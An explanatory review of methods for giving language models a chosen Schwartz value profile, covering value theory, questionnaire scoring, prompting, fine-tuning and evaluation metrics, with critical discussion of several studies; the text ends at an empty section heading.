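# Giving language models a chosen Schwartz value profile: methods, predictive accuracy and limits

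## What is a Schwartz value profile, and how can a model be given one?

A Schwartz value profile is a list of scores showing how much a person prioritizes each of a fixed set of basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The set comes from a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992 and later refined. Survey researchers use these profiles to study voting, religious observance, consumer purchases and other behavior. More recently, computer scientists have tried to make large language models answer questions, argue or give advice as a person with a chosen profile would.

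### The basic values

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Honesty, for example, may matter to someone at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns one specific action, object or situation. Values are tied to feelings, and people use them as standards for judging policies, events and each other. People rank their values, and an action depends on the relative importance of all the values relevant to it. In Schwartz's example, going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence and work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

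Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the last two, because social interaction and group life go smoothly only if people restrain impulses that might hurt others. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last value is also next to the first.

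| Value | Central goal | Narrower values in the refined theory | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | No split | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | No split | Borders openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | No split | Self-enhancement |
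| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | No split | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
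| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The third column contains seventeen values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) added two more, for a total of nineteen. Face, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies on the border between power and security. Humility, which earlier questionnaires had mixed in with tradition, lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence.

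The finer division can matter for prediction. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued societal security tended to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict that view. The nineteen values can also be measured reasonably well across cultures. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested 53,472 people and reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered all nineteen from 9,590 Chinese respondents.

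### The value circle

Neighboring values on the circle are compatible, so one action can serve both. Someone who seeks personal success (achievement) usually strengthens their social position (power) as well. Values far apart on the circle conflict. A person seeking novelty is likely to undermine traditions, and a person pursuing their own success may get in the way of others who need help. The four higher-order groups summarize these conflicts as two oppositions, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

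Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the circle of values is a continuum, which researchers can divide into four, ten or nineteen parts depending on how much detail they need. Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most.

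A researcher who knows how one value correlates with something else, such as an opinion, can use the circle to guess how the other values correlate with it. Religiosity, for example, correlates most positively with tradition, and the correlation usually falls step by step in both directions around the circle to its lowest point at hedonism.

Schwartz writes in i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022) that people pursue opposed values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A single decision forces a trade-off between those values, and a profile is useful because it indicates which one a person is likely to favour.

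### From questionnaire to profile

Researchers usually measure a person's value profile with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), so they don't have to name values or think about them in the abstract. One portrait describes someone who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things, and a high rating raises the respondent's power score.

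The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) has several versions. The 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the nineteen values. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey repeated every two years, used a 21-item version for its first eleven rounds. The 21-item version is noisier. Schwartz's repository lists an average alpha (a measure of how well the items for one value agree, with a maximum of 1) of .57 for the 21 items and .77 for the PVQ-RR when both measure the ten values.

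Anyone who takes target profiles from the European survey can run into two problems with its scales. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the older scale with the numbers reversed, so that 1 stands for "very much like me". The survey also switched to a new 20-item scale in its 2025–26 round. Researchers cannot compare its scores directly with the old ones, according to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025).

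To score the responses, the researcher averages the ratings of the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's mean rating across all items. This subtraction, called mean-centering, corrects for some people rating nearly everything as important while others stay in the middle of the scale. Schwartz considers a correction of this kind critical when comparing people, because behavior follows from trade-offs between values and so depends on their relative importance.

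This example uses two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, and three values from the new European scale, which measures each with two items. The self-direction items are about forming one's own opinions and making one's own decisions, the achievement items are about being successful and having one's achievements recognized, and the conformity items are about never breaking rules and never making others angry.

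| Value | Ana's ratings | Average | Centered | Ben's ratings | Average | Centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | +1 |
| Achievement | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Conformity | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −1 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Mean | | 4.5 | 0 | | 2.5 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have the same priorities, even though a raw score of 3.5 marks her least important value and his most important one. The table also shows that the values in a profile can't all be high, because centered scores balance around zero and one value can be above the mean only if another is below it. A respondent who rated every item 6 would have a centered score of zero for every value, showing no priorities among them.

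In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) argue that subtracting a person's mean rating can discard meaningful information, because someone who rates every value low may be less guided by values than someone who rates several of them high.

Giving a language model a value profile also requires choosing between raw and centered scores. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the target profile as ten raw scores between 1 and 6, whereas *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses nineteen centered scores. Ana and Ben would be two different targets with raw scores but the same target with centered scores.

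### Four ways to give a model a profile

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on psychological testing of language models, uses psychological terms for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. In this sense, a model has a default value profile, which it expresses when nobody has asked for one. Researchers can try to move the model to a target profile using four main methods.

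- Prompting puts the target profile, or the part of it that bears on the question, into the instructions that the model receives. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training has set, stay as they were.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on example texts that fit the target, so that the model expresses the profile without a reminder in the prompt, a procedure that Kang and colleagues call value injection. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for this, a cheap technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.
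- Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same request, one that expresses the wanted value and one that does not. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.
- Activation steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing text, and leaves the weights alone. Researchers take the average difference in activations between texts that express a value and texts that do not, and add this difference, the value vector, back in while the model generates its answer.

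The methods combine easily. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for instance, add a prompt to both DPO (with LoRA) and activation steering.

### Three purposes

Researchers give models value profiles for different reasons, and a method that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

Kang and colleagues want to predict people's opinions. Large surveys are expensive, and it is easier to collect a group's values once than to ask for its opinion on every new issue. A model with the group's profile could then answer survey questions in the group's place. The test is whether its answers match those of real people with this profile on questions beyond the value questionnaire. Schwartz's work gives some reason to expect that they will, since he lists studies from some twenty countries that link value priorities to voting, environmental behavior, choice of occupation and more. But he also stresses that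 several values may lie behind any one opinion, so two people can hold the same opinion for different reasons. A profile also leaves out the circumstances that often determine what a person thinks about an issue.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh want advice that fits the person asking, and they state that they do not aim to predict users' choices. They assess whether the priorities expressed in a response match the user's profile. Advice may therefore succeed even if the user does something else, which would be an error in a forecasting study. To score the values expressed in free text, they use an LLM judge, a language model that rates how strongly a response expresses each value. A second judge checks that the reasoning is still sound.

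A developer may also want to change the model's own dispositions, meaning how it behaves toward everyone when it has no user profile to follow. Ye and colleagues consider such control useful for user experience, safety and alignment. Agreement with a survey is weak evidence that the change has worked. To test it, the developer has to remove any instruction that mentions values, put the model in unfamiliar situations and see whether the profile persists. The model's original scores also matter, because chat models lean toward caring, prosocial values by default, and one that scores high on benevolence after training may have done so before.

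### Measuring the match

Kang and colleagues use the normalized mean squared error (NMSE). Both sets of scores are first put on a scale from 0 to 1, which for six-point ratings means subtracting 1 and dividing by 5. NMSE is then the average squared gap between the model's scores and the target's:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose Ana's raw profile is the target. Her averages of 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5 become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A model that scores 4.5 on all three values gets 0.7 for each, so the gaps are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average to an NMSE of about 0.027. An NMSE of zero is a perfect match, and 0.04 corresponds to a typical gap of one point on the six-point scale.

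A weakness of NMSE is that a model can achieve a low error by matching the general level of the ratings without getting their order right. The model in the example has no priorities, yet its error is small. Ben has exactly the same priorities as Ana, but his scores differ from hers by 0.4 on every value, so his NMSE is 0.16, six times the model's.

Spearman rank correlation (written ρ), by contrast, compares only the order of the values, by converting each profile's scores to ranks and correlating the ranks. A result of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Ana and Ben correlate at 1. If a model put achievement first, self-direction second and conformity third, its correlation with Ana would be 0.5. For the model that scores everything equally, ρ is undefined because there is no order to compare. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compute ρ only over the values relevant to a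 given request, which may be few. With three values and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the correlation for a single response is crude and the average over many responses is more informative.

Since ranks ignore how far apart the scores are, Poole and Jahanbakhsh add the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This treats each profile as a distribution, with every value receiving a share of a total of 1. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

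$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If a user's shares for three values are 50, 30 and 20 percent and a response emphasizes the three equally, the divergence is only about 0.025, so a small divergence can still mean a visible difference in emphasis. Some centered scores are negative, so they also need rescaling before they can be used as shares. Two studies that rescale differently will get different divergences from the same responses.

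## How far can a prompt alone set the profile?

A prompt is the simplest way to give a model a profile, and the researcher can change the profile with the next request. The shortest such prompt names one value and leaves the rest unspecified. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) call this value anchoring in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, where they test it with the PVQ-RR, the 57-item questionnaire that measures the nineteen values.

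### Value anchoring

The anchoring prompt gives the usual questionnaire instructions and then tells the model to answer "as a person that is", followed by a short description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity. The descriptions come from a different questionnaire, so the anchor doesn't repeat any item that the model has to rate. The model then rates all 57 items in one session. Rozen and colleagues compared this with four other prompts:

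- The basic prompt contains only the questionnaire instructions.
- The demographic prompt adds a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt adds a character sketch of two or three sentences, which the model wrote beforehand.
- The names prompt adds a title and a surname, drawn from five ethnic groups.

They ran 300 sessions per prompt on each of six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They repeated everything at two temperatures, which set how random a model's output is. They took their human survey data from Schwartz and Cieciuch.

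Most combinations of model and prompt produced an average ranking of the values close to that of people, with rank correlations above 0.8. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception, with a very low correlation. The average ranking is a weak test, though, because a model could match it while giving the same answers in every session. People differ from one another in ways that follow the pattern of the value circle.

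To compare this pattern, Rozen and colleagues computed the correlations between all nineteen values and drew a map in which strongly correlated values lie close together. The map of the human data is roughly a circle. They rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances that remained. A result of zero would mean identical maps. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7:

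| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Anchoring came closest to the human map on four of the six models. Personas tied with it on GPT-4, and the demographic prompt did slightly better on Gemma 2 27B. Anchoring had the best fit on every model at a temperature of zero. With the basic prompt, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers in every session or to rate items for the same value inconsistently.

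Rozen and colleagues then looked at how an anchor changes the rest of the profile. They aligned the sessions with the anchored value at position zero on the circle and averaged the scores at each distance from it. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance to a low point on the opposite side. The curve was close to a sine wave, though this was less clear for Gemma 2 9B than for the other models.

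This explains the better fit. A model anchored on stimulation also scores self-direction high and conformity low, and a model anchored on tradition does the reverse. Across many sessions, stimulation therefore correlates positively with self-direction and negatively with conformity, as it does among people.

### Values, or knowledge of how people answer?

A model's coherent answers seem to reflect knowledge of how certain kinds of people would answer more than values of its own. With the basic prompt, which gives the model nobody to imitate, the answers mostly lacked this coherence. With an anchor, the same weights produced a traditionalist in one session and a thrill-seeker in the next. Rozen and colleagues also conclude that a language model is not an individual with one coherent set of priorities.

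The prompt mentions only one value and the model works out the other eighteen, so it must know something about how the values relate as well as be able to follow an instruction. Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may learn these relations from their original training text or from later training on human feedback, but their experiment can't separate the two. Schwartz's theory is also widely published, so the training text may include descriptions of which values conflict.

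Such knowledge may be enough to predict survey answers. The experiment offers little evidence about the model's own dispositions, because the instruction was present throughout and the model only filled in a questionnaire.

Anchoring also gives limited control over the profile. The researcher picks one value and gets the typical profile of a person who holds it, but a real person may value both universalism and power, even though Schwartz's circular model makes that combination unlikely. The model's own leanings also affect the results. When GPT-4's scores were averaged over all the anchors at a temperature of zero, concern for nature ranked near the top, with a centered score of 0.98. In the human data it ranks twelfth of nineteen, at −0.10. GPT-4 also rated dominance over others at −2.14, well below the human average of −1.40.

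### From ratings to dialogue

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) tested whether naming a value in the prompt changes what a model writes in conversation. Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual safety training, wrote the next turn in 1,000 short everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response. The value prompt also asked that the response align with a named value, and the test was repeated for each of Schwartz's ten values.

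A separate classifier then judged whether the value was present before and after the model's turn. Counting only the values present afterwards would be misleading, because many dialogues already expressed the value. Abbo and Belpaeme therefore sorted the dialogues into four groups: those that gained the value (G), retained it (R), lost it (L) or lacked it both times (N). The score for a value is

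$$S = G + R - L - 0.5N$$

A loss counts more heavily than a continued absence, since some values have no natural place in a given conversation. They then rescaled the score so that 0 is the worst possible result for that set of dialogues and 1 the best. For self-direction, the counts were as follows:

| Self-direction | Baseline prompt | Value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | 175 | 550 |
| Retained | 192 | 292 |
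| Lost | 118 | 18 |
| Absent both times | 515 | 140 |
| Score S | −8.5 | 754 |
| Rescaled score | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The average rescaled score across the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction gained the most, and conformity gained the least, rising from 0.44 to 0.54. Abbo and Belpaeme list universalism among the values that benefited most, but it rose by only 0.12, from a baseline of 0.81 that left little room for improvement.

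The classifier makes the size of these gains uncertain. On a labeled test set, it reached an F1 score of 0.66 (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right, and its maximum is 1). It was right only 52 percent of the time on self-direction, the value with the largest gain. It also read both the previous turn and the model's response, so a "retained" value may come partly from text the model didn't write. Because the prompt names the value, a response could also score well by repeating the word. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect on one older model than for the exact numbers.

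### Several values at once

A profile contains many values, so a prompt can list several of them, or only those relevant to the question. Models often neglect some of the listed values. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-4o ignoring part of a list of Schwartz values and proposes a method that searches for a better-worded instruction. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

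PICACO starts with an instruction and 50 sample requests, then repeats two steps up to ten times. In the first step, the model answers the requests, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, rates how well each answer expresses each target value, and PICACO keeps the best answers. In the second, PICACO generates new versions of the instruction and picks the one that makes those answers most likely.

The theory behind the method uses total correlation, a quantity from information theory that describes how strongly several things depend on one another. In practice, the search favors answers with a high value of

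$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q(v_k \mid x,y)\;-\;\log q(s \mid x,y)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, and *q(vₖ | x, y)* is the rating for the *k*-th of the *K* target values. The last term penalizes answers that copy wording from the example texts *s*, and β sets the balance between the two parts. The logarithms discourage neglect of any one value. If one answer has ratings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for four values and another has 0.6 for each, the first has the higher average. But adding logarithms ranks answers by the product of their ratings, which is 0.07 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

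Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of four Schwartz values. A set that they label Confucianism contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and one that they label modern liberalism contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. GPT-4o judged the answers to 800 new requests on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Confucianism | GPT-3.5 Turbo, liberalism | Llama 3.1 8B, Confucianism | Llama 3.1 8B, liberalism |
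|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
| Plain request for the values | 3.31 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| Handwritten, with example answers | 3.62 | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.03 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

The plain request lowered the score in three of the four cases. PICACO raised it in all four, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, although the handwritten instruction did slightly better on Llama. The handwritten instruction did badly on 72 more requests of unfamiliar kinds, such as creative writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower with it than with no instruction. PICACO still helped on those requests, but only by about 0.1 points. The plain request worked much better on o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, than on the two older models, which suggests that stronger models depend less on careful wording. PICACO still produced the largest gain on o4-mini.

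Some answers also got high ratings for Schwartz values just by naming the target values in generic remarks that had little to do with the request. Jiang and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of irrelevant answers and report that human judges supported this correction. The same problem could affect any study that counts values in text without checking whether the text answers the question.

The two sets exclude the hardest cases. Jiang and colleagues consider it implausible for one answer to express all ten values, so they chose groups that existing philosophies combine. For directly opposed pairs, such as tradition and hedonism, they offer a few example responses and a theoretical extension. PICACO also aims to express every listed value, not to rank the values by priority.

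### Asking for a stated strength

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extends value anchoring by specifying how strongly a value is held. The prompt tells the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. A second kind of prompt leaves the value unnamed and shows the model three short texts that a user has supposedly written or agreed with. All three express the value at about the intended strength, and the model has to infer the user's values from them.

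Checking the result requires measuring how strongly a text supports a value, and LLM judges are unreliable when they assign a number directly. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it), the models disagreed on the sign of the score for 48 percent of the texts. They agreed more often about which of two texts supported a value more strongly.

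Kim and colleagues therefore built a collection of reference texts, with up to 10,000 for each value, and had five models compare them in pairs. Each text *i* gets a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the following formula fits the outcomes of the comparisons as well as possible:

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two texts of equal strength each win half the time, and a text that is stronger by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time. The strengths are converted to the scale from −10 to +10. To score a new response, a judge model ranks it among five reference texts that range from strong opposition to strong support, then repeats this with two other sets of five. The response gets the score that best fits its three positions. With ranking, disagreement about the sign fell to 29 percent, and the scores matched existing human labels better.

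However, Kim and colleagues fitted each value's scale separately, so scores for different values are not comparable. A response that scores +6 for benevolence and +4 for power does not necessarily put benevolence first. The method can show whether a prompt raised or lowered a value, but it can't directly confirm that a response ranks values in the same order as a target profile.

### Where control of strength fails

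Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 requests and 32 values, twelve of them from Schwartz's theory. The models fell into three groups:

| Response to value prompts | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak, especially when told to reject a value | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Strong in both directions | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

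Gemma 3 27B was also the judge, so its own place in the table may be less reliable. The newest closed models in the test date from 2025, and the grouping may not hold for their successors.

Negative targets caused the most trouble. In one test, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and the model had to choose between giving money to charity and buying a long-awaited luxury. Grok 4 kept the money, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role, Phi-4 proposed splitting the money, and Qwen3-32B donated it with a confused justification. Refusals were most common for strongly negative targets, but they don't fully explain the models' resistance. Phi-4 refused universalism and benevolence prompts less often than most models, yet its answers hardly changed.

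Prompts also controlled some values better than others. They could raise hedonism but not easily lower it. Security was already high by default, so prompts mostly lowered it. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. In one test, responses averaged 7.1 when the prompt asked for conformity and 4.7 when it asked for its rejection. When the prompt instead asked for rejection of conformity's two narrower values, obedience to rules and avoidance of upsetting others, the average fell to −1.7. A more specific description can therefore help, although prompts that built humility out of conformity and benevolence were less able to lower it than prompts that named humility.

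Combinations of values followed Schwartz's circle to some extent. Two similar values could rise together, and asking for more of one than the other shifted the balance as intended. With opposed values, one usually dominated. When Kim and colleagues asked for five values at once, one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative, the strongly positive value largely determined the response. The values with negative targets mostly moved toward neutral without becoming negative. Conformity could even fall when a prompt asked for slightly more of it but strongly favored universalism. This seriously limits attempts to reproduce a whole profile, because the lower half of the profile has much less influence than the top value.

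The effect of a prompt also fades. Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B a benevolence target in the first turn of a 100-turn conversation and did not repeat it. With both the strongly positive and the strongly negative target, the responses gradually drifted toward neutral, slightly faster with the negative one.

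## How does fine-tuning write a profile into the weights?

A prompted profile fades over a long conversation. Fine-tuning puts the profile into the model itself, so the prompt doesn't have to repeat it. Kang and colleagues published the Value Injection Method in December 2023. As far as they knew, it was the first attempt to fine-tune a model on a full set of Schwartz values. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and compared it with prompted models, including the May 2023 version of ChatGPT. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study's results are weak evidence about how fine-tuning compares with prompting today.

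They trained with LoRA, in which the matrix added to each original weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Kang and colleagues used a rank of 8, so *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. A typical matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 17 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of all 17 million.

Each training example pairs a prompt with a correct answer, and training adjusts *A* and *B* to make each next word of that answer more probable. The profile never appears in the prompts, but it determines which answers count as correct, and the model learns it from thousands of these answers.

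### The 128 target profiles

The targets come from the European Social Survey. Kang and colleagues computed ten value scores for each of 54,763 respondents in 28 countries and grouped respondents with similar scores into clusters. They chose 100 clusters because adding more barely tightened the groups. Each cluster's average scores became a target profile, as did each country's, for a total of 128.

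Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each profile. They also trained two partial versions per profile to see what each half of the method contributes, for a total of 384 models. All the target profiles are group averages, which hide much of the variation among individuals.

The profiles may also have their high and low scores swapped. Kang and colleagues print three of them in full, with benevolence scores of only 2.1, 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale where they take 6 to mean "very important". GESIS reports that benevolence averaged 4.96 in the survey's 2012 round, with a standard deviation of 0.83 across individuals. A large cluster of Europeans with an average of 1.5 is hard to believe. Most likely, nobody reversed the survey's raw scale, on which 1 means "very much like me". Reversing the three scores gives 4.9, 5.5 and 5.4, which are ordinary.

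This would not invalidate a test of whether a model reproduces its training numbers, but the numbers would describe the opposite of the real group's priorities, which matters when the model has to predict that group's opinions. The examples below take the scores at face value, as Kang and colleagues do.

### Training on arguments

The training material is a collection of 9,324 short arguments. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) gathered them for *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* from six sources, including debate topics, newspaper articles and religious texts. Each argument has a conclusion ("We should abandon the use of school uniform"), a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. Three crowdworkers marked the values behind each argument. Kang and colleagues use these labels as tags for the ten basic values, and one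 argument can have several tags.

In the first training task, argument generation, the prompt asks the model what it would say about a conclusion. The correct answer contains the argument from the dataset and begins with either "I would say" or "I would not say". To choose between them, Kang and colleagues look up the target score of every value tagged in the argument and take the lowest. If *T* is the set of tagged values and *v<sub>z</sub>* is the target score for value *z*, the model learns to say "I would say" when

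$$\min_{z \in T} v_z \ge 3$$

One of the printed profiles has tradition at 4.2, stimulation at 3.4, security at 3.1, conformity at 2.9, power at 2.8, hedonism and universalism at 2.7, achievement at 2.3, and benevolence and self-direction at 2.1. The rule then works as follows:

| Argument | Tagged values | Lowest score | Correct answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any argument with these two tags | Tradition, security | 3.1 | "I would say" |
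| Any argument with these two tags | Tradition, universalism | 2.7 | "I would not say" |
| Abandon school uniforms, because many parents can't afford them | Security | 3.1 | "I would say" |
| Keep the Olympic Games, because they build friendship between nations | Benevolence, universalism | 2.1 | "I would not say" |

Kang and colleagues reason that people are unlikely to make an argument that rests on something they don't care about, even if it also appeals to a value they hold. This is plausible for some arguments. For example, a traditionalist who doesn't care about nature may not defend a custom by saying that it protects forests.

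### What the minimum rule loses

The second row of the table shows the main drawback. Tradition is by far this group's top value, yet the model learns to reject an argument from tradition because the argument also mentions universalism. Averaging the two scores would give 3.45 and reverse the answer.

Arguments with more tags are also less likely to pass the rule. Only three of the ten values in this profile reach 3. If tags fell at random, an argument with one tag would pass 30 percent of the time, one with two tags 7 percent and one with three tags less than 1 percent. Real tags are not random, but arguments normally have several. In the earlier dataset that supplied about half of these arguments, annotators were told to select one to five values per argument, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025). They most often selected the caring half of benevolence, and benevolence is one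 of this profile's two lowest values. Much of the training for this profile therefore consists of arguments that the model should not make, with little indication of what it should say instead.

The cutoff discards differences in strength as well. Tradition at 4.2 counts the same as security at 3.1, and conformity at 2.9 counts the same as benevolence at 2.1. Because the cutoff applies to raw scores, its results also depend on how generously people use the scale. Ana and Ben, the invented respondents from the first section, have identical priorities. Ana's raw scores are 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5, so her model would accept any argument about her three values. Ben's are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so his model would accept only arguments that rest on self-direction alone.

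This problem becomes severe if higher survey scores mean that a value is more important. In the 2012 averages that GESIS lists, all ten values score above 3, with power the lowest at about 3.5. A model trained on that average profile would learn to answer "I would say" to every argument in the dataset. Kang and colleagues chose 3 as the cutoff because it is near the middle of the scale, and they acknowledge that the best cutoff may differ between profiles.

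The rule also does not depend on which side an argument takes. Two people can appeal to benevolence for opposite conclusions about assisted suicide, and a model with a high benevolence target would learn to produce both arguments. The task therefore mainly shapes the reasons a model gives, and only indirectly affects the positions it takes.

### Training on ratings

The second task, question answering, keeps the differences in strength that argument generation discards. The prompt presents an argument as a first-person statement, asks how well it describes the model, and offers the six answer options of the PVQ. The correct answer names a value, states its importance and gives the matching number, for example: "Because I think tradition is somewhat important to me, my answer is 4."

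The options are whole numbers, but the targets have decimals. Kang and colleagues therefore round at random, with the odds set by the decimal part. For tradition at 4.2, the correct answer is 4 in 80 percent of cases and 5 in 20 percent, so the average over many examples is

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 4.2$$

A universalism score of 2.7 is rounded to 3 in 70 percent of cases and to 2 in the other 30 percent. Ordinary rounding would turn both 2.7 and 3.1 into 3 and erase the difference between them.

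In question answering, an argument with several tags produces one training example per tag. For the argument tagged with both tradition and universalism, the model learns to answer 4 or 5 when its answer names tradition, and 2 or 3 when it names universalism. This keeps every value but gives the same statement two very different correct ratings. The examples don't establish how much a person with this profile would agree with the argument as a whole, whereas argument generation does so crudely.

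The full method trains on both tasks together, for five passes through the data.

### Recovering the profile from a questionnaire

Kang and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model by giving it the 40-item version of the PVQ without mentioning the profile, then comparing its ten scores with the target. For the prompted models, the instructions included the target scores, either alone (the short prompt) or with a definition of every value (the long prompt). The table gives the average NMSE over the 128 profiles. Its square root times 5 is the typical gap in points on the six-point scale.

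| Model | NMSE | Typical gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, short prompt | 0.196 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, long prompt | 0.189 | 2.2 |
| ChatGPT, long prompt | 0.146 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned, argument generation only | 0.182 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, question answering only | 0.053 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned, both tasks | 0.034 | 0.9 |

The full method's typical gap was less than half that of the prompted models, and its error barely changed with different sampling settings. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the different questionnaires, since the targets come from the survey's 21 items and the test uses 40. Schwartz reports an average alpha of only .64 for the 40-item version.

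A gap of 0.9 points is still large for these targets. Nine of the ten scores in the example profile lie between 2.1 and 3.4, so errors of this size could change most of their order. Kang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would show whether this happened.

The paper also doesn't compare the models with a baseline that gives every item the same answer. Answering 3 to every item would give an NMSE of 0.016 on the example profile, and 0.044 and 0.064 on the other two printed profiles. These average about 0.041, close to the fine-tuned models' 0.034, though three profiles are too few to represent all 128.

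The prompted models did far worse on these three profiles than a fixed answer would, so they were probably wrong about the general level of the ratings as well as the order. In one set of examples, prompted LLaMA gave 5, 5 and 4 to items about creativity, fun and tradition, while the fine-tuned model gave 3, 4 and 2. If the targets really are inverted, they would contain low scores for values that most people and most models rate highly, so a model that ignored the instructions would miss by a wide margin. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning could then come from learning to give lower numbers.

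### How much of the gain is practice with the format?

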